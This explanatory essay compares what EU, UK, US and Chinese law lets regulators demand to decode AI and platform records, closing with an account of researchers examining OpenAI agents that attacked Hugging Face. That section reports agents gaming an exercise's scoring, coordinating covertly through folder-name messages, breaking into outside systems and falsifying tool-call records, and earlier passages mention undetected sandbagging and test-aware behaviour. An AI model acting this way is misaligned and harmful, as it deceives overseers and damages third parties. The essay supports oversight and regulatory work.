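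The DSA doesn't define those four terms. On an ordinary reading, the company would have to say what it built the system to do, how the system turns inputs into a ranking, how it behaves in use and how the company tested it. The testing is probably the easiest part for a regulator to follow up, because companies usually keep test results on file.

Article 40(3) yields only an explanation, but other articles let the Commission examine a company's systems and records itself. Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), lets the Commission order a company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. The Commission can also require the company to keep the documents needed to assess compliance. Article 69 lets officials inspecting a company's premises copy its records and demand explanations of its IT systems, algorithms and data handling. A company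 that obstructs an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its turnover.

*DSA Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that regulators may ask for data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of algorithms. The legislators evidently didn't expect regulators to rely on explanations alone.

As written, Article 72 comes close to a duty to decode, but it relies on officials knowing which entries need explaining. An official who found `"rsn":"K2"` in a database would see that K2 is a code and could order the company to explain it. The same official might never think to ask about `rlx_hold`, because it looks self-explanatory.

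### Codebooks and catalogues for researchers

Under Article 40(4), independent researchers studying "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, can apply through a national coordinator for data that platforms don't publish. The coordinator in the company's home country normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out what the company must then supply.

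Article 15(2) of the regulation requires the company to give researchers "any additional information needed to access and understand the requested data". Its examples are codebooks, which list what each field and code means; changelogs, which record what changed and when; and architectural documentation, which describes how the parts of a system fit together.

This wording is broader than the ship and aircraft rules, and it isn't limited to documents that already exist. When OpenAI told the news publishers that it had no documentation of what all its log fields meant, Rule 34 gave them little basis to object. Under this regulation, a vetted researcher could argue that the company has to write the meanings down because they are necessary to understand the data. The regulation allows an exception where the information could create a significant vulnerability in the company's service. In that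 case the company must notify the coordinator and, where possible, propose alternative information. The regulation doesn't specify who decides whether the alternative is good enough.

Each company must also publish a DSA data catalogue that describes the data researchers can request, its structure and its metadata. The company must update the catalogue regularly but does not have to list everything, and researchers can request data that isn't listed. The news publishers might have learned of OpenAI's 78 million conversations from such a catalogue, though it could also have omitted them.

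The rules on analysis tools are weaker. Under Article 15(3), a company can't restrict researchers' use of standard analytical tools in ways that may hinder their work, unless the coordinator's request explicitly allows it. This rule would have helped the publishers, who said OpenAI refused to install some of their software. But the regulation doesn't require companies to supply tools. Article 15(2) covers information, and a program is arguably not information, so a company whose data opens only in its own software might be able to withhold that software. If the coordinator decides that the data must stay in a secure environment, it must get documents showing that the environment's operator provides enough computing power for the project.

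A company can ask the coordinator to change a request on the grounds that the company itself can't access the data, and the regulation's preamble mentions encryption as a possible cause. The coordinator then considers whether the company has substantiated the claim and whether the lack of access is permanent. OpenAI could presumably make this argument about content encrypted with keys that only its customers hold. Commercial considerations don't justify an automatic refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions on access.

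The preamble lists examples of data that researchers can request, including the data a platform uses to personalize recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Researchers could use this data to check a company's explanation of its ranking system. However, they have no right to the explanation the company gave the regulator under Article 40(3), so the regulator would have to share it.

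### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million (*Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025). Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of the fine to researcher access. The rest concerned deceptive design and advertising transparency. The researcher access was to public data under Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, not to the internal data covered by Article 40(4). The decision therefore does not show how strictly the Commission would judge a codebook, or an explanation under Article 40(3).

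X turned away most of the researchers who asked for its public posts in bulk. For five months after the duty took effect, it had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. It rejected people for having no institutional affiliation or being based outside the EU, and it read "systemic risks" so narrowly that a study of how bad actors used the site might not qualify. Researchers it accepted got small quotas through its API, the interface programs use to request data. X also prohibited scraping, or automatically collecting data from public pages. It sold equivalent access to anyone for at least $5,000 a month.

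The remedy came in July 2026, when the Commission accepted X's plan. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, speed up its screening and remove the ban on their scraping from its terms. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

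In February, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access to X's public data without quotas until the end of June, for research ahead of the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).

The fine is under challenge in the EU's courts. The applicant argues, among other things, that the Commission relied on evidence it hadn't disclosed and denied the applicant full access to the file (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The United States has announced that it will join the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

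Even if X carries out the plan, researchers may not get the data they need to check how its systems work. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok and saved all the posts and metadata the platforms sent to them. They then requested the same content through the research interfaces.

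On Instagram, a minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts that had appeared in the feeds. On TikTok, about a fifth of the posts became unavailable within weeks, and political posts disappeared at roughly twice that rate. For the posts that remained, TikTok's research interface supplied 32 of the 186 fields that its website sends to a browser. The missing fields were mostly moderation labels, labels for AI content and flags showing that the platform had reduced a post's reach. Even a perfect codebook for the 32 supplied fields would not help a researcher find out whether TikTok had demoted a post.

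Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected their own data. X's promise on scraping therefore matters, but it only removes a contractual ban, and X could still block scrapers technically. Bekavac and Palmieri also doubt that the audit will catch this kind of omission. Auditors under the DSA have largely checked procedures, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

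### Ofcom's tests, interviews and encryption offence

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, more detailed powers over social media, search and pornography services. Ofcom can send a company an information notice requiring it to "obtain or generate" information. Ofcom could therefore order a company to write a missing list of field codes, if the demand was proportionate. If a record isn't legible, the company must supply a legible copy or one that Ofcom can readily make legible. Ofcom can then require the company, or its current or former officers, to explain the document.

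Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) is stricter than the Act about what counts as a clear answer, although it isn't binding. Under the guidance, Ofcom should be able to understand a response without consulting other information. The bank's log would not meet this standard unless the bank explained its codes in the same response.

Ofcom can also make a company test its own algorithms. It sets the parameters of the test, and either supplies the test data or specifies how the company should assemble it. For example, it could supply a password-protected file containing a particular kind of illegal content, to find out how well the company's software detects it. The company's employees run the test, and Ofcom can require them to let it watch in real time, usually by screen share. Ofcom can repeat the test later to check whether a fix has worked.

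A test like this shows what the system does, so Ofcom doesn't have to rely on the engineers' description of it. But Ofcom can't operate the system itself, and in most cases it expects to ask only for aggregate results such as averages and percentages. It also prefers companies to use a separate test server where they have one, to avoid disrupting the service. Ofcom would then need some assurance that the test server runs the same version of the algorithm as the live service.

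The Act gives Ofcom two powers that help it learn what a company's staff know. Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert who writes a report at the company's expense, and current and former staff must give the expert reasonable assistance. During an investigation, Ofcom can also interview current employees and former employees who worked there at the relevant time. The bank isn't a regulated service, but a similar rule for AI agents would let a regulator question the engineer who knew what `rlx_hold` meant, even after the engineer had left. The Act also limits the use of compelled answers in criminal cases against the people who gave them, which removes one reason for staff to say as little as possible.

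A company commits an offence if it answers a notice with encrypted information that Ofcom can't understand, intending to prevent Ofcom from understanding it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. This can apply to a senior manager whom the company has named as responsible for the response, if the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. Because the prosecution must prove intent, a company that passed on files its customers had encrypted and had no key to them would probably not be guilty. The offence covers only encryption, so unexplained codes like K2 would not count.

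A related offence covers deliberately suppressing information, which includes destroying "the means of reproducing" a record that isn't in legible form. A company that deleted its only copy of an old tokenizer to keep Ofcom from reading its logs could be guilty even if it kept every log.

### When the explanation is correct but nobody can check it

Regulators already make decisions that depend on how ranking systems behave. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed over a "rabbit hole effect", as reported in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). To see how much an explanation can contribute to a decision like this, suppose a regulator asks an invented video app whether it limits the extreme dieting videos it shows to teenagers. The app's engineers explain that it gives each video a score and shows the highest-scoring videos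 first:

score = 0.7 × chance of watching to the end + 0.3 × chance of sharing

Suppose a separate program flags dieting videos, and the app halves their scores for viewers under 18.

The regulator still has no way to tell this explanation from a false one. Engineers who had misremembered the rule, or were describing a version the company had since replaced, would sound equally convincing. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI and EU data protection law, gives the example of a hospital that changes the model behind a diagnosis tool without recording the change in its documents. The regulator might then order safeguards that aren't relevant to the new model.

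With the app's logs and a codebook, the regulator could check the explanation. Suppose one entry for a 15-year-old reads `pw=0.90 ps=0.40 fl=1 s=0.375`, where `pw` and `ps` are the chances of watching and sharing, `fl=1` marks a dieting video and `s` is the final score. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.75, and half of that is 0.375, so the entry matches the explanation. A logged score of 0.750 would suggest that the app had not halved it. A short program could repeat this check for millions of entries.

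The calculation would not reveal a dieting video that the app had failed to flag. To find one, the regulator would have to look at a sample of videos or run a test with its own examples, as Ofcom can. The calculation also would not explain the 0.90, which comes from a machine-learning model. The engineers can say what they trained the model to predict, but they may not know why it gave this video such a high number. In *Outside the Black Box*, Leerssen describes the machine learning that platforms use to moderate and select content as uniquely resistant to human explanation. He argues for "observability", which involves real-time access to platform data, over further attempts to make the algorithms transparent.

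The main argument for requiring explanations is that they take little work to produce. A few engineers could describe the app's formula in an afternoon, while the publishers spent years getting usable ChatGPT logs. An explanation also exposes no users' data and fewer trade secrets than source code would, and it helps the regulator read the logs correctly. If the app halves scores only after it writes the log entry, then a logged score of 0.750 does not indicate wrongdoing, and an engineer is most likely to point this out.

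However, the company chooses what to mention, and even a complete description of the formula doesn't show what one 15-year-old saw on a particular evening. The Online Safety Act provides for access to that information in one situation, when a coroner is investigating a child's death. Ofcom can then require a company to provide information on what the child saw and how algorithms brought it to them.

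An explanation therefore can't replace the means to decode, but a regulator should usually ask for an explanation first. It should also ask the engineers which records would show the explanation to be wrong. It could then pick some log entries at random, give the engineers everything except the final scores, and have them work out the scores before anyone looks at the logged ones. If their answers didn't match the log, the regulator would know which entries to ask about next.

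## What AI laws let a regulator demand

The EU's AI Act covers AI products whether or not they belong to a large platform. It distinguishes an AI system, the finished product, from the general-purpose model inside it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The rules for systems and models differ and take effect on different dates, so a regulator investigating one agent may need one article to get the system's log and another to get the model's weights.

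In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the changes, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as it now stands. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the articles on logs, source code and model evaluations, but it delayed the start of the logging duties.

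### Logs of high-risk systems

The Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The logging rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The rules mostly do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

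The fictional bank's customer service agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the bank also let it decide who gets a loan, the agent would count as high-risk, and the regulator could rely on three articles to read its log.

Under Article 12, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a loan agent, the bank would choose the fields, and Article 12 doesn't require it to explain them.

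Article 13(3)(f) comes closer to requiring a format document. The instructions for use must describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs. A regulator can obtain these instructions as part of the system's technical documentation. But a "mechanism" could be just a log viewer, and a company might explain how to search it by date without defining K2. The bank built its agent for its own use, so it would be writing the instructions for its own staff and might easily leave out the meaning of `rlx_hold`, which they already know.

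On a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the company to give a regulator the documents needed to show that the system complies and access to the logs the company controls. The documents must be in an official EU language that the regulator easily understands, but this requirement does not address codes.

On a generous reading, Articles 13 and 21 together create a duty to decode logs, because Article 21 gives the regulator the log and Article 13 provides the means to interpret it. Whether a competent outsider could read the log would depend on how strictly regulators read the word "interpret". Regulators have a year before the first of these duties applies, which is enough time to publish guidance that instructions must define every field and code.

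### Training data and source code

Under Article 74, the national regulators who check products on the EU market also have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the company used to train and test it, where relevant to their task. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*.

Source code is harder to get. The regulator must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and audits based on the company's data and documentation have failed or proved insufficient. Section 7612 of the US tax code similarly makes source code a last resort.

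Regulators can make little use of these powers for now. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so a regulator can hardly argue that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

Article 74 doesn't mention weights, and a company could reasonably object that weights aren't source code, since training produced them and no programmer wrote them.

The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 also gives national regulators general powers, including the power to reverse-engineer products. They can therefore lawfully do what Piccinelli and Gubian did with the Costa Concordia's disk, but this power doesn't oblige the manufacturer to help.

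### Products built on a company's own model

The Digital Omnibus added a new Article 75a, which gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against model developers. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The first group includes ChatGPT and Claude but not the bank's agent, which runs on another company's model.

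The AI Office can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It can also make the company retain data and documents. During an inspection, officials can copy records, ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. If a company delays, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

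These powers resemble those in the Digital Services Act, but they apply even when a product has too few users to count as a very large platform. They also come closest to a duty to supply expertise. If OpenAI's logs contained a name like `rlx_hold`, an official could have an engineer explain it on the record. But inspectors can enter only premises inside the EU, and most of the engineers who know the answer may work in California. A written order for explanations would reach them more easily than an inspection.

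### Requests, evaluations and fines for general-purpose models

For the models themselves, the Commission can start with a request for information under Article 91. The request can cover the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any additional information needed to assess whether they comply, which could include a tokenizer or a list of field codes. Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, Article 91 doesn't mention generating information, so a developer that had never written such a list could argue that it had nothing to provide.

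The AI Office can next evaluate the model under Article 92 (European Commission, *Article 92*) if the information it obtained is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. Before access is requested, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission may request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

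A developer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (European Commission's *Article 101*).

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

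### What access to a model can include

Article 92 does not specify what "technical means and tools" are. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in much of the detail. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under Article 2 of this regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions for the developer to provide it, including a time limit. The decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow for the experts to finish their tests.

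The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It can include:

- access through an API, or the internal access that staff use
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its employees, and potentially more

The regulation doesn't define "system state". On an ordinary reading, the term covers what the system holds while running, including the instructions it received, the conversation so far and the model's activations. Experts could then read the activations at one layer, change some of them and observe how the answer changes. Access to weights and infrastructure would let them run such tests.

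The employee-level clause is an equal-access rule, like the Clean Air Act's rule about what carmakers give their dealers. It matters most for reasoning traces. If a developer's staff can read a model's raw trace, the Commission's experts can ask to read it too, even though customers see only a summary. The clause helps with traces the model writes during the evaluation, but a trace from an earlier incident is a stored record, which the Commission would more naturally request under Article 91.

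Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially impede[s]" the evaluation. A rule like this could have helped the news publishers suing OpenAI in their dispute over the sandbox.

The Commission can also make a developer disable logging of the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the developer could study the experts' questions and adjust the model to pass.

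Article 14(5) comes close to a rule on legibility. The Commission can treat a document that a company transmits digitally as never received if it is "inoperable or unusable" and the sender has had a chance to fix the problem. A company that sent an encrypted file without the key would probably miss its deadline. As with the "reasonably usable" standard in American courts, it is less clear whether a file full of unexplained codes counts as unusable.

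### The dispute over the draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026, and industry and safety groups disagreed about how far it should go.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the draft gave the Commission "unlimited" access that went well beyond Article 92. It wanted APIs to be the preferred method and other access a last resort, because weights and source code are extremely sensitive. It considered employee-level access a dangerous precedent, and thought that disabling logs would conflict with developers' duty to keep their models secure, since a company that doesn't log access can't tell who has been using the model.

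The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported both provisions. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, wrote that outside evaluators usually have only API access and can't examine activations or weights. As an example, he cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an independent evaluator, acknowledged that its setup could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

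On access, Uuk has the better argument. An API shows how a model responds to questions, but a regulator investigating a systemic risk may also need to know whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. CCIA Europe's point about security logs is stronger. The final text addresses it slightly, since the Commission can no longer make a developer remove logging measures, only disable them, and, as in the draft, only as far as the evaluation requires. A sensible decision would let the developer record who connected and when, but not what they asked. The experts should keep their own full log, because a developer facing a fine will want to check how they reached their findings.

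AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that employee-level access sets "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", PPC Land reports. The standard does vary by developer, because an equal-access rule ties the regulator's access to that of the developer's own staff. The regulator therefore doesn't have to know in advance what good access looks like, since the developer has already worked that out for its staff. The final wording also makes clear that the Commission isn't limited to employee-level access, so a developer can't weaken an evaluation by restricting its own staff.

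The Commission didn't adopt all of Uuk's suggestions. He wanted longer evaluations of riskier models and guaranteed access to versions of a model without its safety measures, but the final text mentions neither. Employee-level access might include those versions if staff work with them.

### Does access include the developer's interpretability tools?

Suppose a developer's researchers have trained a tool that describes in short phrases what their model's activations represent, and they use it to test the model before release. If the Commission demands the model's weights, its experts will receive billions of numbers. It is unclear whether the Commission can also demand the tool. The regulation doesn't mention interpretability, and the question doesn't appear to have reached a court.

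The Commission could point to the word "tools". According to PPC Land, the March draft required a decision to specify the "technical means, components, and conditions" of access. The final text adds "tools", which suggests that the Commission wanted to be able to name particular tools. The employee-level clause supports the same reading, because if staff can look at the model through this tool and the experts can't, the experts have less access. The Commission could also argue that handing over weights without the means to read them materially impedes the evaluation.

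A developer could reply that Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and that the tool is a separate program, possibly a second model. "Tools" would then mean ways of reaching the model, such as an API or a server login. Article 92 already uses the word, so adding it to the regulation may only have made the two texts consistent. The regulation's preamble still lists means, components and conditions, but not tools. "Levels of access" also sounds more like permissions than like every program that staff use. Finally, an implementing regulation can't extend the powers in the Act, a point CCIA Europe made about another part of the draft.

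The Commission can probably require a developer to let its experts use a tool that employees already use on the model under evaluation, on the developer's premises if necessary. The text supports this because it covers access through tools and uses employees' access as the benchmark. It gives much less support for requiring the developer to hand over a copy of the tool, and almost none for requiring the developer to build a new one.

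Even on this reading, the Commission must specify the tool in its decision, so it has to know that the tool exists. The publishers suing OpenAI faced this problem with Project Giraffe. The Commission can avoid it by asking, in an Article 91 request or the structured dialogue, which tools the developer's staff use to examine the model. A developer that left one out would risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

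If a court adopted the narrow reading, the Commission could still request the results that the developer's researchers obtained with the tool, since test results are information. Its experts could also train their own tool, because they would have the weights and could inspect the system state. That would take time, computing power and rare skills, and the tool might not be reliable.

Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, distinguishes legal opacity, which comes from trade secrets and confidentiality, from technical opacity, which comes from the complexity of the system. She argues that the Act may greatly reduce legal opacity but that technical opacity remains a challenge for regulators. An interpretability tool involves both kinds, because it reduces a model's technical opacity but the developer can keep it secret.

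### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

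The EU sent requests to more than 30 companies under Article 91 of the AI Act, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems. A Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

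In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarized in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

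Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in a test. OpenAI could argue that those models aren't yet general-purpose models under the Act, so the Commission can't evaluate them. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That argument is easier to make if the model later goes on sale.

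The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any decision demanding access to a model under Article 92. The strongest powers in the implementing regulation, including employee-level access and the power to disable logging, are therefore untested.

### California and New York

The two leading American state laws on advanced AI rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

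A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and must indicate whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to include a log. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the right to inspect the model or the records behind a statement. To check a statement, the state must use its ordinary investigative powers, such as the subpoena power that California's attorney general used on OpenAI in September.

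A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as possible, describe what it removed and why. An investigator would then at least know that something is missing.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by making developers record their tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". This would have been a limited duty to decode test results, since nobody can replicate a test without knowing what its settings and scores mean. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

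### Federal access before release

At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government can get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July.

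Access to a model before release is a form of working access, which is more than either state law provides. But the framework is voluntary, so it creates no duty to decode. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, so outsiders can't tell whether officials can examine the models' weights and activations or only send prompts. A developer that fears export controls may well provide more than the order requires, but the government would then depend on its leverage over each company, which a later administration might not use.

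### China's duty to support inspectors

China's rules are shorter than the EU's but address the inspector's problem more directly. Under Article 19 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company under inspection must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labeling the data, and how its algorithms work. It must also provide the "necessary technical, data and other support and assistance". The inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Since 2022, companies that use algorithms to recommend content have had a similar duty and must also retain network logs.

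On its face, this is the broadest duty to decode in any of these AI laws. "Technical support" could cover a key, a format document, a reading tool or an engineer's time, and the inspector doesn't have to specify which in advance. If the fictional bank were in Shanghai, it could hardly refuse to explain K2 and still claim to have given the necessary support. The duty arguably also covers an interpretability tool the company already has, because it doesn't limit support to the model itself.

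The Chinese measures are broad, and they give a company little basis for refusing an excessive demand because they don't define what is necessary, don't require a written decision and don't limit how long inspectors can keep what they receive. The EU's implementing regulation is more cumbersome, but it requires the Commission to state what it wants and match its request to the aims of the evaluation. The Chinese measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they exempt internal research much as the AI Act does.

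Another Chinese law, the 2015 Counterterrorism Law, explicitly requires internet companies to provide interfaces, decryption and other technical support to police and security agencies investigating terrorism. This could require a developer to decrypt a stored reasoning trace, but the power belongs to those agencies, not to the regulators who inspect AI services.

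## The Hugging Face investigation and the reading of reasoning traces

The most detailed public example of outsiders reading AI agents' records is an investigation that no law required. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three researchers study the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. OpenAI showed them raw reasoning traces, which its customers never see, but the researchers still needed a lot of help to understand them.

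*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat the scoring system, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

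### What OpenAI allowed

The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The researchers could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

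METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. The report went through several drafts between 1 and 24 August. According to the researchers, it identifies every removal that was important to their conclusions. One acknowledged gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

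### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI supplied transcripts and message board data. Each transcript records the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. The message board data consisted of 1.2 million entries that the agents had posted for one another.

On the first visit the researchers received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the researchers couldn't tell how much was missing. On the second visit they checked by taking messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more closely and found transcripts for six of the 15, still fewer than half.

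OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided their 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. With about 1,300 transcripts in total, the researchers repeated the test with 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had posted 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

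A regulator could use this test whenever two records cover the same events. It would not have to take the company's word that a set of files is complete, although the company would still control both records. The wider set also changed the findings. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. The researchers discovered these only on their third visit and could not rule out having missed others.

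### What it took to read the records

The board had no text boxes. An agent posted a message by creating a folder and writing the message as its name, which limited the length. To share a file, agents cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each one separately. More than a million of the 1.2 million entries were these pieces. The researchers sorted them into 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but had time to inspect far fewer.

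The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not work out when each action happened with the time and computing power available. Exact timing matters in an attack involving hundreds of agents, because the order of events shows which agent gave another an idea.

The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They assumed that the steps between these moments were evenly spaced in time. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120. Step 105 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30.

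To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easiest. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

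The agents' vocabulary was harder. The message that started the main board was:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The letters `zz` put the message at the top of a list that the agents' software sorted in reverse alphabetical order. `ARV010841` identified the flaw that the agent was supposed to use. `NO_CONSUMER` meant that the rest of the program discarded the output of the flawed part, so the exercise was impossible. The agent was asking the others for ideas.

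For most of the investigation, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of some large project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Ordinary words could mislead them too. In computer security, "poisoning" usually means planting false data, but these agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen an exercise's answer through a shortcut and expected the scoring system to disqualify them for it. No format document could have explained this vocabulary, because the agents had made it up within days, so the researchers had to learn it by reading.

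They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how OpenAI had assembled the data. Without those interviews, they could easily have mistaken a quirk of OpenAI's search for something the agents did.

### The model that read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if the average were only one million, the whole set would contain roughly a billion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 30 years to finish it.

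The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 in free credits. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them a version of Sol without the security filters that had at first interfered with the analysis. OpenAI therefore controlled both the evidence and the only practical way to read it in the time available.

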